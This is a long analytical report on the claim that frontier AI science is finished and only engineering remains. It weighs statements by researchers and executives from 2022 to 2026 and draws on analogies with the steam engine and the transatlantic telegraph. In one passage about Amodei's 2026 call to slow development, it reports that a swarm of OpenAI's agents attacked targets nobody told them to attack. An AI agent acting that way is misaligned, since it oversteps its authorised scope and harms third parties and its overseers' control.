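# Is the Science of Frontier AI Finished? The Claim That Only Engineering Remains, and Its Critics

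## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the methods that produce them. Some of the people who build these models hold that the basic science is now largely finished and that only engineering and reducing risk remain. This report calls that view the completion claim. Critics answer that fundamental problems are still open, such as how a model could keep learning after its release.

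Whether the completion claim is true affects how AI developers should spend their money. They have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts published in February 2026. Buying chips and electricity is sensible if the claim is true, but if an idea is missing, some of that money would do more good in research groups that are looking for it. The claim also affects forecasts of how quickly AI will progress. The same experts think it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. They give shortages of data and energy as possible causes of a slowdown, and a missing idea would be another.

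The claim also matters for safety. If the science is finished, making AI safe is a matter of effort, such as more staff, more testing and more care. Otherwise, someone has to discover something first, and no budget can guarantee a discovery by a given date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in its field and attributes it to the pace of technical change.

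### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers. Most leading models use a design from 2017 called the transformer. In each layer, a step called attention compares every token with the tokens before it, scores how much each one matters, and mixes in their information in proportion to the scores. A second step then reworks each token's list separately. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A text of a million tokens contains about half a trillion pairs.

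The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software measures the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Developers repeat this update for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) has published one recent recipe in unusual detail. It pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens. Only 49 billion of the weights are active for any one token, which reduces the computation needed.

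A freshly pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers give it further training, called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can score answers automatically by checking a result or running the code. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained a single model to imitate them all, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes pretraining followed by post-training, but in far less detail.

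The remaining ingredients come in when people use the model. Test-time compute is computation that a model spends on a question after training, typically by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The history in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) dates the shift to test-time compute to OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, which did better at mathematics and coding when it produced longer reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs, while recent ones owe more to post-training and test-time compute. Finally, developers wrap the model in software that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to operate. A model is called an agent when it runs in a loop with this software. It proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats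 until the task is done.

### Science, engineering and the steam engine

In this report, science means finding out why something happens and what is possible, and engineering means making something work to a specification. For example, an engineer might try ten step sizes and keep the one that trains a model fastest. Asking why that step size worked best, and whether it would still work best in a model a hundred times larger, is science.

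Not everyone in the field uses the words this way. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun calls modern AI an "engineering science", by which he means a science of inventing new artifacts, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That’s Not a Bad Thing*. In that sense, inventing the transformer was science, and "the science is finished" would mean that no more inventions of that importance are needed. In the stricter sense, it would mean that we know why transformers work.

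In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi told a large AI conference that machine learning had become alchemy because its practitioners did not understand their own methods. LeCun replied, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, that working devices have almost always come before the theory of them. His favourite precedent is the steam engine, and he said the complaint was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

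The dates support him. Watt began his improvements in the 1760s, while thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, was firmly established only after 1850, according to University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether engines could be improved without limit. He found that they could not, and that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern notation, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine running between 100 °C and 30 °C can therefore never convert more than about 19 per cent, whatever fluid it uses and however well its parts fit. Decades of tinkering had not revealed this limit. Carnot's result drew little notice at first and led to no immediate gain in efficiency, according to the American Physical Society's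 *June 12, 1824* (2009).

So engineering can precede science by several decades and still succeed. The physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, writing in Quanta Magazine (2021), takes the steam engine as the best illustration of fundamental ideas that emerge from long practical experiment, and sees AI as a possible new case. But the AI ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat that the engineers of the past built on natural science, whereas deep learning started from a loose metaphor about the brain. He is partly right about steam, because the early engines relied on the weight of the atmosphere, which seventeenth-century experimenters had already established. Still, nobody had a theory of heat engines, and the builders managed without one.

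### Kuhn's terms

The completion claim sets science against engineering, but a lot of everyday research falls between the two. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn supplied the usual vocabulary for this research in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In his broad sense, a paradigm is the whole set of theories, instruments, techniques and values that a scientific community shares. In his narrower sense, it is a model achievement that later researchers imitate, such as Newton's *Principia*. Kuhn called research inside a paradigm "normal science" and compared it to puzzle-solving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that puzzle-solvers expect a reasonable chance of success, depend mainly on their own skill, and use familiar methods. Scientists usually set aside results that do not fit the paradigm, called anomalies. But if enough troublesome anomalies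 accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, the field enters a crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old one.

DeepSeek's report contains a good example of a puzzle. Transformers have side paths that carry information past each layer unchanged. An earlier proposal widened these paths into several parallel streams, with a table of numbers at each layer to mix them. This improved performance, but training often became numerically unstable in models with many layers. DeepSeek addressed this by allowing only mixing tables whose entries are never negative and whose rows and columns each add up to one. Such tables cannot amplify a signal, even when many are applied in sequence. The fault was known, the mathematics was old, and the team had good reason to expect a fix like this to work. In Kuhn's terms this is normal science, but someone who says that "only engineering remains"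 may mean exactly this kind of work.

Roth (2026), in *AI research is dead, long live AI*, suggests that if ChatGPT was a Kuhnian revolution, the normal science that followed consists of applying language models to one human task after another. Roth, who comes from language research, finds this work boring and attributes it to a belief that general intelligence has already arrived, at least in some weak sense.

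### Three readings

The completion claim can mean at least three things.

- **The sufficiency reading:** known methods, improved and enlarged, are enough to reach a stated goal.
- **The routine reading:** new ideas are still necessary, but only of a kind that ordinary trial and error finds.
- **The understanding reading:** we have a theory that explains and predicts how these systems behave.

Watt's engines show that the sufficiency reading can hold while the understanding reading fails. If the goal was to pump water out of mines, better cylinders and condensers were enough, without thermodynamics. People can also understand a problem very well and still be unable to reach the goal. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of a precise weather forecast a year ahead. Chaos theory explains why nobody can make one.

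An example for the routine reading is DeepSeek's goal of handling a million tokens with manageable computation and memory. With ordinary attention, the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the length of the text, which DeepSeek calls a prohibitive bottleneck. Its engineers compressed the stored information about earlier tokens and made some layers use only a selection of the compressed entries. At a million tokens, the new model needs 27 per cent of its predecessor's computation per token and 10 per cent of its memory for earlier text. The old methods were not enough here, and the new ideas came from ordinary development work.

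Whether compressed attention is a new idea or only an improvement to a known method depends on how broadly the known methods are defined. If it is only an improvement, the sufficiency reading survives. But a definition as broad as "neural networks trained by small steps that reduce an error" covers almost everything in the field since the 1980s, which makes the claim nearly impossible to refute. Once the list of known methods is fixed, the sufficiency and routine readings can't both be true of the same goal, because the goal needs no new ideas under the sufficiency reading but does under the routine reading. Both are false if the goal needs an idea that routine work would not produce.

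The goal matters at least as much as the list. The easiest goal is useful products. Narayanan thinks that today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, and that the obstacles are reliability, integration, regulation and the slow reorganisation of work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is a much harder goal. A third goal is AI that does AI research. Narayanan points out that this could mean either a program that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that work, which has existed for years, or a replacement for the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model was still well below its human researchers and engineers. Narayanan treats self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence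 as separate dimensions, none of which implies another. If that is right, a person can consistently accept the sufficiency reading for products and reject it for AGI.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the sufficiency reading would be someone naming a goal, listing the methods, and reaching the goal with only those methods. Steady progress towards the goal as developers add computing power, data and tuning is weaker evidence for it. A stall that persists while spending rises is evidence against it, and so is a success that depended on an unlisted method. The list therefore needs a date. A forecaster in 2023 who listed larger pretraining runs and training on human preferences would have left out the trained reasoning that o1 made prominent a year later. It is hard to say whether the older methods would have got as far by themselves, because developers adopted the new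 one once it worked. The claim must also specify a limit on resources, since a method that needs more electricity than anyone can generate is not sufficient in practice.

To judge the routine reading, we have to look at how researchers overcame past obstacles. The reading is more plausible if many groups found the necessary ideas quickly by testing variants. A well-known, well-funded problem that stayed unsolved for decades, or was solved only with an idea from outside the field, would count against it. Hindsight complicates this judgment because solved puzzles tend to look easy. The confidence of insiders is weak evidence either way. On Kuhn's account, commitment to the paradigm is a condition of normal science, and scientists explain anomalies away for as long as they can, so we should expect practitioners to sound confident whether or not a crisis is coming.

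The understanding reading has the most explicit tests. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say a mature theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble about its limits. To be useful, it should greatly reduce trial-and-error tuning, predict the effects of a choice of training data, and give safety work a rigorous foundation. They see the beginnings of such a theory, for example in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or computing power. But they grant that theory still plays little part in daily practice. They think the difficulty is complexity, because nothing about the training process is hidden. The update rule fits on one line, and researchers can record every weight at every step.

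Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, adds in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a strong theory extrapolates to conditions far from those in which people developed it. For example, the law that describes falling objects on Earth also describes the orbit of the Moon. Fitted formulas may not extrapolate this far, and Nguyen finds relatively few theories of deep learning that do.

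Whether a theory gives enough understanding also depends on what it is supposed to predict. Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict averages and other coarse statistics of training, and they prefer accurate predictions of the typical case to guarantees about the worst case. Such a theory might forecast a model's average error very accurately and still leave its developers unable to predict whether the model will deceive a particular user. That could be enough for someone designing the next training run, but a safety engineer would need more.

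## What AI researchers and executives have said for and against it

### "The Game is Over", May 2022

The best-known version of the claim that only engineering remains is a Twitter post. In May 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented Gato, a transformer that could chat, describe images, play video games and control a robot arm. A columnist at The Next Web was unimpressed and compared it to a console that stores 600 games. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, replied on 14 May, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

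The rest of the thread is less sweeping. De Freitas said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, and to give them smarter memory and more kinds of data. "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI," he wrote. But he added that these problems needed research, and gave the example of S4, a design that carries a running summary of a text forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. He ruled out "philosophy about symbols", apparently meaning the older view that an AI needs special machinery for handling symbols and rules.

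De Freitas's position fits the routine reading better than the sufficiency reading. He expected people working on memory, speed and data to produce new ideas, possibly even a replacement for attention. He also listed safety alongside sampling speed as something to improve.

His optimism had some basis. DeepMind had trained Gato in three sizes, and the largest was clearly the best, according to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*. It had only 1.18 billion weights, and language models with hundreds of billions had already made large gains, so it was reasonable to expect a bigger Gato to be better. But the results from three sizes of one model could not establish whether a bigger version would improve enough to count as AGI.

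The cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus responded almost immediately. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he called the view "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but conceded that the name was not entirely fair because de Freitas knew that scale alone was not enough. Marcus complained that de Freitas's list took nothing from psychology, linguistics or philosophy, except perhaps "smarter memory". As evidence of the problem, he noted that the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut riding a horse but struggled with a red cube on top of a blue cube. He considered this the same kind of failure that the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker had described in 1988, and argued that success on some problems did not guarantee success on the rest. That is true, but the errors he cited in 2022 do not establish that later systems would also fail.

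Later that year Marcus restated his opponent's view as the belief that AI "doesn't need a paradigm shift", only more data, more efficiency and bigger servers. He left out the research that de Freitas had called for. By February 2025, Marcus was writing in Fortune (2025) that about half a trillion dollars had gone into the premise that simply adding data and chips would lead to AGI. Few people would defend that premise, and it isn't what de Freitas had written.

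LeCun, then at Meta, joined the debate on 17 May 2022. He thought the field was making some progress towards human-level AI but lacked several basic concepts. "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how," he wrote. In his view, machines still had to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do. They also had to predict the effects of their own actions, cope with an unpredictable world, and plan by dividing a task into subtasks. He could not say how long this would take, because he did not know how many other concepts were missing.

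LeCun considered scaling necessary but not sufficient, which contradicts the claim that known methods are enough to reach human-level AI. But he also required every new concept to be compatible with gradient-based learning, the usual way of training models in small steps, so even his own programme would fall within the broadest list of known methods.

### The debate at ICML

Two months later, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, held a debate on a similar motion, "Progress towards achieving AI will be mostly driven by engineering not science." ICML announced eight speakers, and seven took part. Sella Nevo of Google, François Charton of Meta and Maya Gupta of the company Didero spoke for the motion. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University led the other side, with Pulkit Agrawal of MIT, Ida Momennejad of Microsoft and Sujoy Ganguly of Unity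 Technologies. The organisers planned live votes right before and after the debate, but their event page gives no results.

In *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate*, Cho (2022) used three examples to argue that engineering alone would never have led to the large language models of the time, though he did not deny that impressive engineering had produced them.

The first was next-word prediction, which he traced to a paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon from 1950. IBM's translation researchers revived it in the late 1980s, and several groups working on neural networks revived it again later. The idea has an exact mathematical meaning. If p is the true distribution of text and q is the model's, the model's average prediction error is

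L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. D(p‖q) measures how far the model is from the truth and is never negative. The error is therefore an upper bound on the entropy, and training lowers that bound. Better hardware lets developers lower it further, but the idea of reducing this quantity didn't come from the hardware.

Cho's second example was the rectified linear unit, a simple function that outputs max(0, x). Earlier networks mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Around 2010, groups in Toronto and Montreal showed in different ways that the simpler function could work well. In Toronto, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton derived it by imagining infinitely many copies of an on-off unit, with the same weights but different thresholds. The stronger the input, the more copies switch on, so the total rises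 in almost a straight line. Cho granted that enough tuning might eventually have made sigmoids work, but he suspected the field would have given up first.

The third example was the shortcut connection, the side path past each layer that DeepSeek's engineers later widened and stabilised. It solved a problem that Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio had analysed mathematically in the early 1990s. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by a local slope. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4. If we ignore the weights, ten such layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, and the early layers learn almost nothing. A shortcut adds a layer's input to its output, giving y = x + f(x). The slope becomes 1 + f′(x), and the 1 gives the signal a path along which it does not shrink. According to Cho, the research community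 took decades to find this solution.

This last case doesn't fit the routine reading well, at least as a description of the past, because researchers knew about the problem and trial and error was slow to solve it. But Cho's examples can't settle whether science is still needed, since someone could accept all of them and reply that the necessary science has now been done. About the future, he only predicted that engineering would "very soon" come to a crossroads where science would be needed to choose the road.

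The motion was also weaker than the claim that only engineering remains. Engineering could take up most of the hours or money, making progress "mostly" engineering, while progress still depended on one discovery every ten years. Cho was assigned his side under the debate's British Parliamentary format, so his speech is better evidence of how good the case is than of how many researchers believed it.

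### The statements of 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." According to TIME, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Because this definition is about work, a system could meet it without learning as a child does or inventing a new branch of physics.

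In that sentence, Altman asserted the sufficiency reading for that goal. Elsewhere in the same post he rejected the understanding reading, writing that there was "still so much we don't know". He also described models that reason at length as the "next paradigm", only a few weeks after the release of o1. If he meant "paradigm" seriously, OpenAI's confidence rested partly on a method that was then new. About two weeks after the post, when rumours spread that OpenAI had already made its breakthrough in secret, Altman told fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

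In June, Altman came closer to saying that the science was over. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the scientific insights behind GPT-4 and o3 had been hard-won but "will take us very far". In other words, the discoveries nobody could have counted on had already happened. He didn't rule out further ones, and the same essay says AI may help find better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware.

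The essay also lists solving the alignment problem as the first remaining step. Altman meant by this being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and do what people collectively want over the long term, which is much more than reducing risk. Someone who accepts his goal therefore can't call the remaining work engineering without first explaining how engineers would obtain that guarantee.

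Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2025 interview that models still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and that they were very strong in some areas but surprisingly weak in others. His benchmark for AGI was whether a system could invent a hypothesis instead of only proving one. He said that programs play Go at world-champion level, but asked whether one could have invented Go, or found relativity with the information Einstein had.

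Hassabis nevertheless thought that AGI was probably three to five years away. The two statements are compatible under the routine reading if he expected large research teams to find the missing pieces on a roughly normal schedule. One reason to doubt that schedule is the age of the hierarchical planning problem, which was also on LeCun's list. Researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. A problem that old may need more than a few extra years of work, though the earlier researchers had far less computing power to test their ideas.

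LeCun still held his view in early 2025, when he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025).

Ilya Sutskever's dissent was more surprising, because he co-founded OpenAI and de Freitas had cited him in support in 2022. In a podcast interview in November 2025, Sutskever argued that an age of scaling, which he placed roughly between 2020 and 2025, was giving way to an age of research. He said scaling had given companies a low-risk way to spend money, because they knew that more data and computing power would produce a better model. He accepted that a hundredfold increase in scale would still make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything. He also said that the models generalise far worse than people do. His argument goes against the sufficiency reading, and probably against the routine reading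 too, since he was asking for something the field's usual recipe doesn't supply.

De Freitas had also cited Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that keep improving with more computation win in the long run. By 2025 Sutton too had turned against language models as the route to intelligence, and Marcus welcomed the change in *Game over for pure LLMs*. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because someone can believe that the best methods are the ones that scale and still think that today's developers are scaling the wrong one.

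Marcus took all this as vindication. In late 2025 he wrote of the scaling route to AGI, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, "I said it would never work. It didn't." This was premature as a verdict on AI progress. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that by the second half of 2026 OpenAI's model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Marcus can still say that enlarged pretraining did not achieve this by itself. Reasoning models make the dispute hard to settle because they can be described as either scaling or a new idea.

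### Amodei and Brockman in early 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the sufficiency reading at length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute". The hypothesis is that clever techniques and new methods don't matter very much compared with computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of measures that keep the calculations numerically stable.

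Amodei's hypothesis is more useful than a slogan because it gives a dated list, but the list is broad. He counts both next-word prediction and reinforcement learning as objectives that can scale, so his fifth item covers the trained reasoning that surprised many outsiders in 2024. The hypothesis would be in doubt if some necessary ability did not improve however much data, computation and reward were used.

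Patel pressed him on one candidate, learning on the job. Patel argued that a human video editor spends months learning an employer's tastes and is far more valuable after six months than on the first day, while language models do a passable job on the first day and do not improve. Patel also raised a version of Sutton's objection, that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of special training environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet.

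Amodei agreed that "there is a genuine puzzle here", since models train on trillions of tokens and no person ever sees trillions of words, but he guessed that it probably didn't matter. He tentatively suggested that a human brain starts with a great deal of structure from evolution, while a model starts from random weights, so pretraining partly substitutes for evolution. A trained model can also learn from its context, the text it is given, and a million tokens may correspond to days or weeks of human reading. He said that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" to reach what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. By this he means AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners that can also operate a computer as people do.

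He was sure that existing methods were enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue. When it came to the country of geniuses, he said "I don't know for sure" and allowed that there might be gaps. He put the chance of getting there within ten years at about 90 per cent, and had a hunch, at closer to even odds, that it would take one to three years. His main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, in which a deployed model retains what it learns from experience, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

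The two sides disagree most clearly over whether long context is a research problem or an engineering one. Patel observed that context lengths had grown rapidly until 2023 and then much more slowly, and that users saw quality fall in very long texts. Amodei replied, "This isn't a research problem. This is an engineering and inference problem." Developers have to train the model on long texts and then find room in the chips' memory for the stored information about every earlier token. DeepSeek's compressed attention supports him on memory and cost, but it doesn't show that a model that can consult six months of notes is as good as an editor who has learned from doing the job for that long.

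Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of progress towards AGI in the spring, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). By AGI he meant AI that could manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He expected it within a couple of years, though it would still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks and weak at some basic ones. He also credited OpenAI's latest pretraining run with about "two years' worth of research". His position is closest to the routine reading, since an executive who believed that existing methods only needed scaling up would be unlikely to boast of the research.

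A percentage of the way to AGI is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much work remains, and the last fifth could be the easiest or the hardest. Around the same time, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but he was thinking of an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Brockman and Huang may well agree about what the models can do and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

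### The second half of 2026

After the summer of 2026, fewer executives talked about having found the recipe, and more talked about AI that improves AI. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast, according to Axios. The singularity here means the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development. Elon Musk agreed. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in a speech at the International Monetary Fund's meeting that the singularity had begun. He published the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

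Hassabis now speaks of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He has handed over the daily running of DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, where he will focus on the future of AGI. Jeff Dean, until then Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to speed up and eventually automate machine-learning research. Neither move suggests that either man thinks there is nothing left to discover. Both are consistent with Hassabis's list of abilities that AI still lacks, provided AI can help researchers develop them. In that case, the claim that only engineering remains is false today, but the research needed to make it true may go very quickly.

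Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same developments. He agreed that AI would become superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. But Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubted that easier experiments would make the models "dramatically different in nature". He thought Sutskever had declared the era of research somewhat early. If Lambert is right, engineering will be finished before the science is, because coding agents are making ideas easier to carry out and good ideas scarcer by comparison.

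Amodei's emphasis also changed. In September, he called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He had two reasons: AI was now helping to build its successors across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack (Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Amodei wrote that if a slowdown gave alignment research even an extra year or two, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

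He was asking for time as well as investment, which suggests he doesn't think money alone can buy the missing safety work. But a year or two is a short time for a fundamental discovery, so he seems to expect sustained, fairly normal research to solve alignment. This is the routine reading applied to safety, and it is a more modest hope than the guarantee Altman described.

### How much the testimony is worth

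These researchers and executives know the systems better than almost anyone, and most of them gain if others believe them. Predictions of early AGI help justify the industry's spending on computing hardware and energy, as Fortune noted when reporting Altman's and Amodei's forecasts. The critics have interests too. Marcus has built a public career on the limits of deep learning, and Sutskever and LeCun have founded companies that appeal more to investors if the leading laboratories are missing something.

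Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. Marcus admitted that his label for de Freitas was unfair. Amodei admitted that he could not explain why models need so much more data than people, which is the weakness his critics point to. His call for a slowdown would also hurt Anthropic if it acted alone. But according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), by November the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. That doesn't prove the call insincere, because he was asking the whole industry to slow down, but it does mean that Anthropic has not yet given up much by making it.

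Patel asked Amodei why, if a country of geniuses was so close, Anthropic didn't buy as many data centres as it could. Amodei answered that even if the technology arrived on time, the revenue might come a year later, which would bankrupt a company that had committed to a trillion dollars of computing power. His answer is sensible, and it means that outsiders can't infer a laboratory's scientific confidence directly from how much computing power it orders.

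While explaining that long context was only an engineering problem, Amodei said he could no longer follow the details, although he had known them in the days of GPT-3. He presumably relied on his engineers, who may well be right. But a chief executive's classification of a problem is partly second-hand, and the engineers rarely give interviews.

The two sides' track records help a little in judging their claims. Patel recalled that Amodei had predicted in 2023 that systems would be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and said that this had come true within the three years. Patel had expected such a system to automate much of office work, but it did not. Altman predicted in June 2025 that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and Astra's results support his prediction. On the other side, Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint,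 and according to Buntz it did disappoint some people. The optimists have been fairly good at forecasting what the models would do next, but we can't infer from any of these successes whether the remaining steps to a harder goal need a new idea.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people having different goals in mind and interpreting the claim differently. Altman defines AGI by economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's standard of a machine that could have discovered relativity, so each could be right about his own goal. De Freitas and Marcus agreed that size alone was insufficient but disagreed about where the other ideas would come from. Nobody quoted here defends the claim when it is interpreted as being about understanding.

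The one substantial disagreement left is over how much it matters that people learn from much less experience than current models do. Amodei, Sutskever and Sutton all accept that this difference exists. Amodei thinks enough data, computation and context can make up for it, while Sutskever and Sutton think it shows that something essential is missing.

### The comparison with cables and the Internet

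Supporters of the completion claim also compare frontier AI with the transatlantic telegraph cables and the early Internet. They argue that in both cases people already knew the principles when large-scale building began: electricity could carry a message along a wire, and computers could exchange data in small packets. The remaining work was to find the money, lay the lines, connect more users and repair whatever broke. In this analogy, the transformer and its training methods correspond to the principles, and the data centres correspond to the cables.

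This comparison supports the sufficiency reading but, like the steam engine example, not the understanding reading. It also assumes that everyone can recognise when the goal has been reached. Anyone can tell whether a telegraph message has arrived in legible form, but Brockman and Huang could not have agreed in the same spring on whether AGI had arrived. LeCun would reject the comparison's premise, since he denies that anyone yet has all the principles. The comparison's accuracy also depends on how much the builders of the first Atlantic cable knew about sending a signal through 2,000 miles of undersea wire.

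## The comparison with the transatlantic cables

The comparison assumes that the science of telegraphy was finished before construction began, and that laying a cable across the Atlantic required only ships, copper and money.

Part of this is true. Telegraph lines had been spreading over land since the 1840s, and a working cable crossed the English Channel in 1851. When the American paper merchant Cyrus Field thought of a cable to Ireland in 1854, he asked the telegraph entrepreneur Samuel Morse whether a current could pass through a wire long enough to span an ocean. Morse correctly assured him that it could, although the historian Bruce Hunt (2020) points out in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* that Morse had no real experience with submarine cables.

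Morse's answer left out speed. In the early 1850s telegraphers noticed that sharp signals sent into an undersea cable came out late and smeared, and ran together when sent in quick succession. Hunt (2004) writes in *Lord Cable* that Michael Faraday soon traced this effect, called retardation, to stored charge. A bare wire on poles stores almost no charge, but an insulated wire in sea water is in effect a very long capacitor, which has to fill with charge before a steady current can flow.

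### Thomson's theory

William Thomson, a young Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, worked out the mathematics in October 1854, after the physicist George Stokes wrote to him about the problem. According to Thomson's *The Theory of the Electric Telegraph* (1855), the letter containing his equation is dated twelve days after Stokes's.

Let V be the voltage at distance x along the cable and time t, I the current, R the resistance of each mile of wire, and C its capacitance, the charge that each mile stores per volt. Current flows in proportion to the steepness of the voltage, so I = −(1/R) ∂V/∂x. Any current that enters a short piece of wire and does not leave it must charge that piece, so C ∂V/∂t = −∂I/∂x. Putting the two together gives

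RC ∂V/∂t = ∂²V/∂x²

This is the equation that Joseph Fourier had already used for heat spreading along a solid bar. A signal in a cable behaves much like warmth creeping along a poker when someone puts the other end in the fire. If an operator connects a battery of voltage V₀ to one end of a very long cable and leaves it connected, the solution has the form

V(x, t) = V₀ · F(t / RCx²)

where F rises gradually from 0 to 1. Time appears only in the ratio t/RCx², so doubling the distance makes every stage of the signal's arrival take four times as long. For a brief pulse, the current at distance x is strongest at a time RCx²/6 after sending. This dependence on the square of the length became known as the law of squares.

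Suppose that on a 300-mile cable the current peaks a tenth of a second after the pulse. On an 1,800-mile cable of the same make, six times as long, it peaks after 3.6 seconds. The pulse also lasts thirty-six times as long, so the operator has to wait thirty-six times as long between signals to keep them from overlapping. In 1855 Thomson applied this reasoning to a 300-mile cable under the Black Sea, which carried at most five words a minute. A cable of the same type laid across the Atlantic would have needed about seven minutes for each word.

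The formula also contains the remedy. Resistance falls as the copper gets thicker, in proportion to its cross-section. Capacitance depends on the ratio between the diameter of the insulation, b, and the diameter of the copper, a:

C ∝ 1 / ln(b/a)

If an engineer makes both the conductor and its insulation six times as thick, the ratio of their diameters and the capacitance stay the same while the resistance falls to a thirty-sixth, which exactly makes up for the extra length. But each mile of cable then needs thirty-six times as much copper and thirty-six times as much gutta-percha, the rubbery tree gum used as insulation.

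Thicker copper reduces the delay even without widening the cable's core. The core of the 1858 cable was three-eighths of an inch across, and its copper strand measured 0.083 inches, according to *The First Transatlantic Telegraph Cable Was a Bold, Beautiful Failure* (Marsh, 2019). Doubling the width of the copper within that core would have cut the resistance to a quarter and raised the capacitance by about 85 per cent, so the delay would have fallen by a little more than half. In January 1857, Faraday mistakenly told a meeting of engineers that a larger wire must be slower because it needs more electricity to charge it. Field was happy to quote him, but Faraday had overlooked the drop in resistance.

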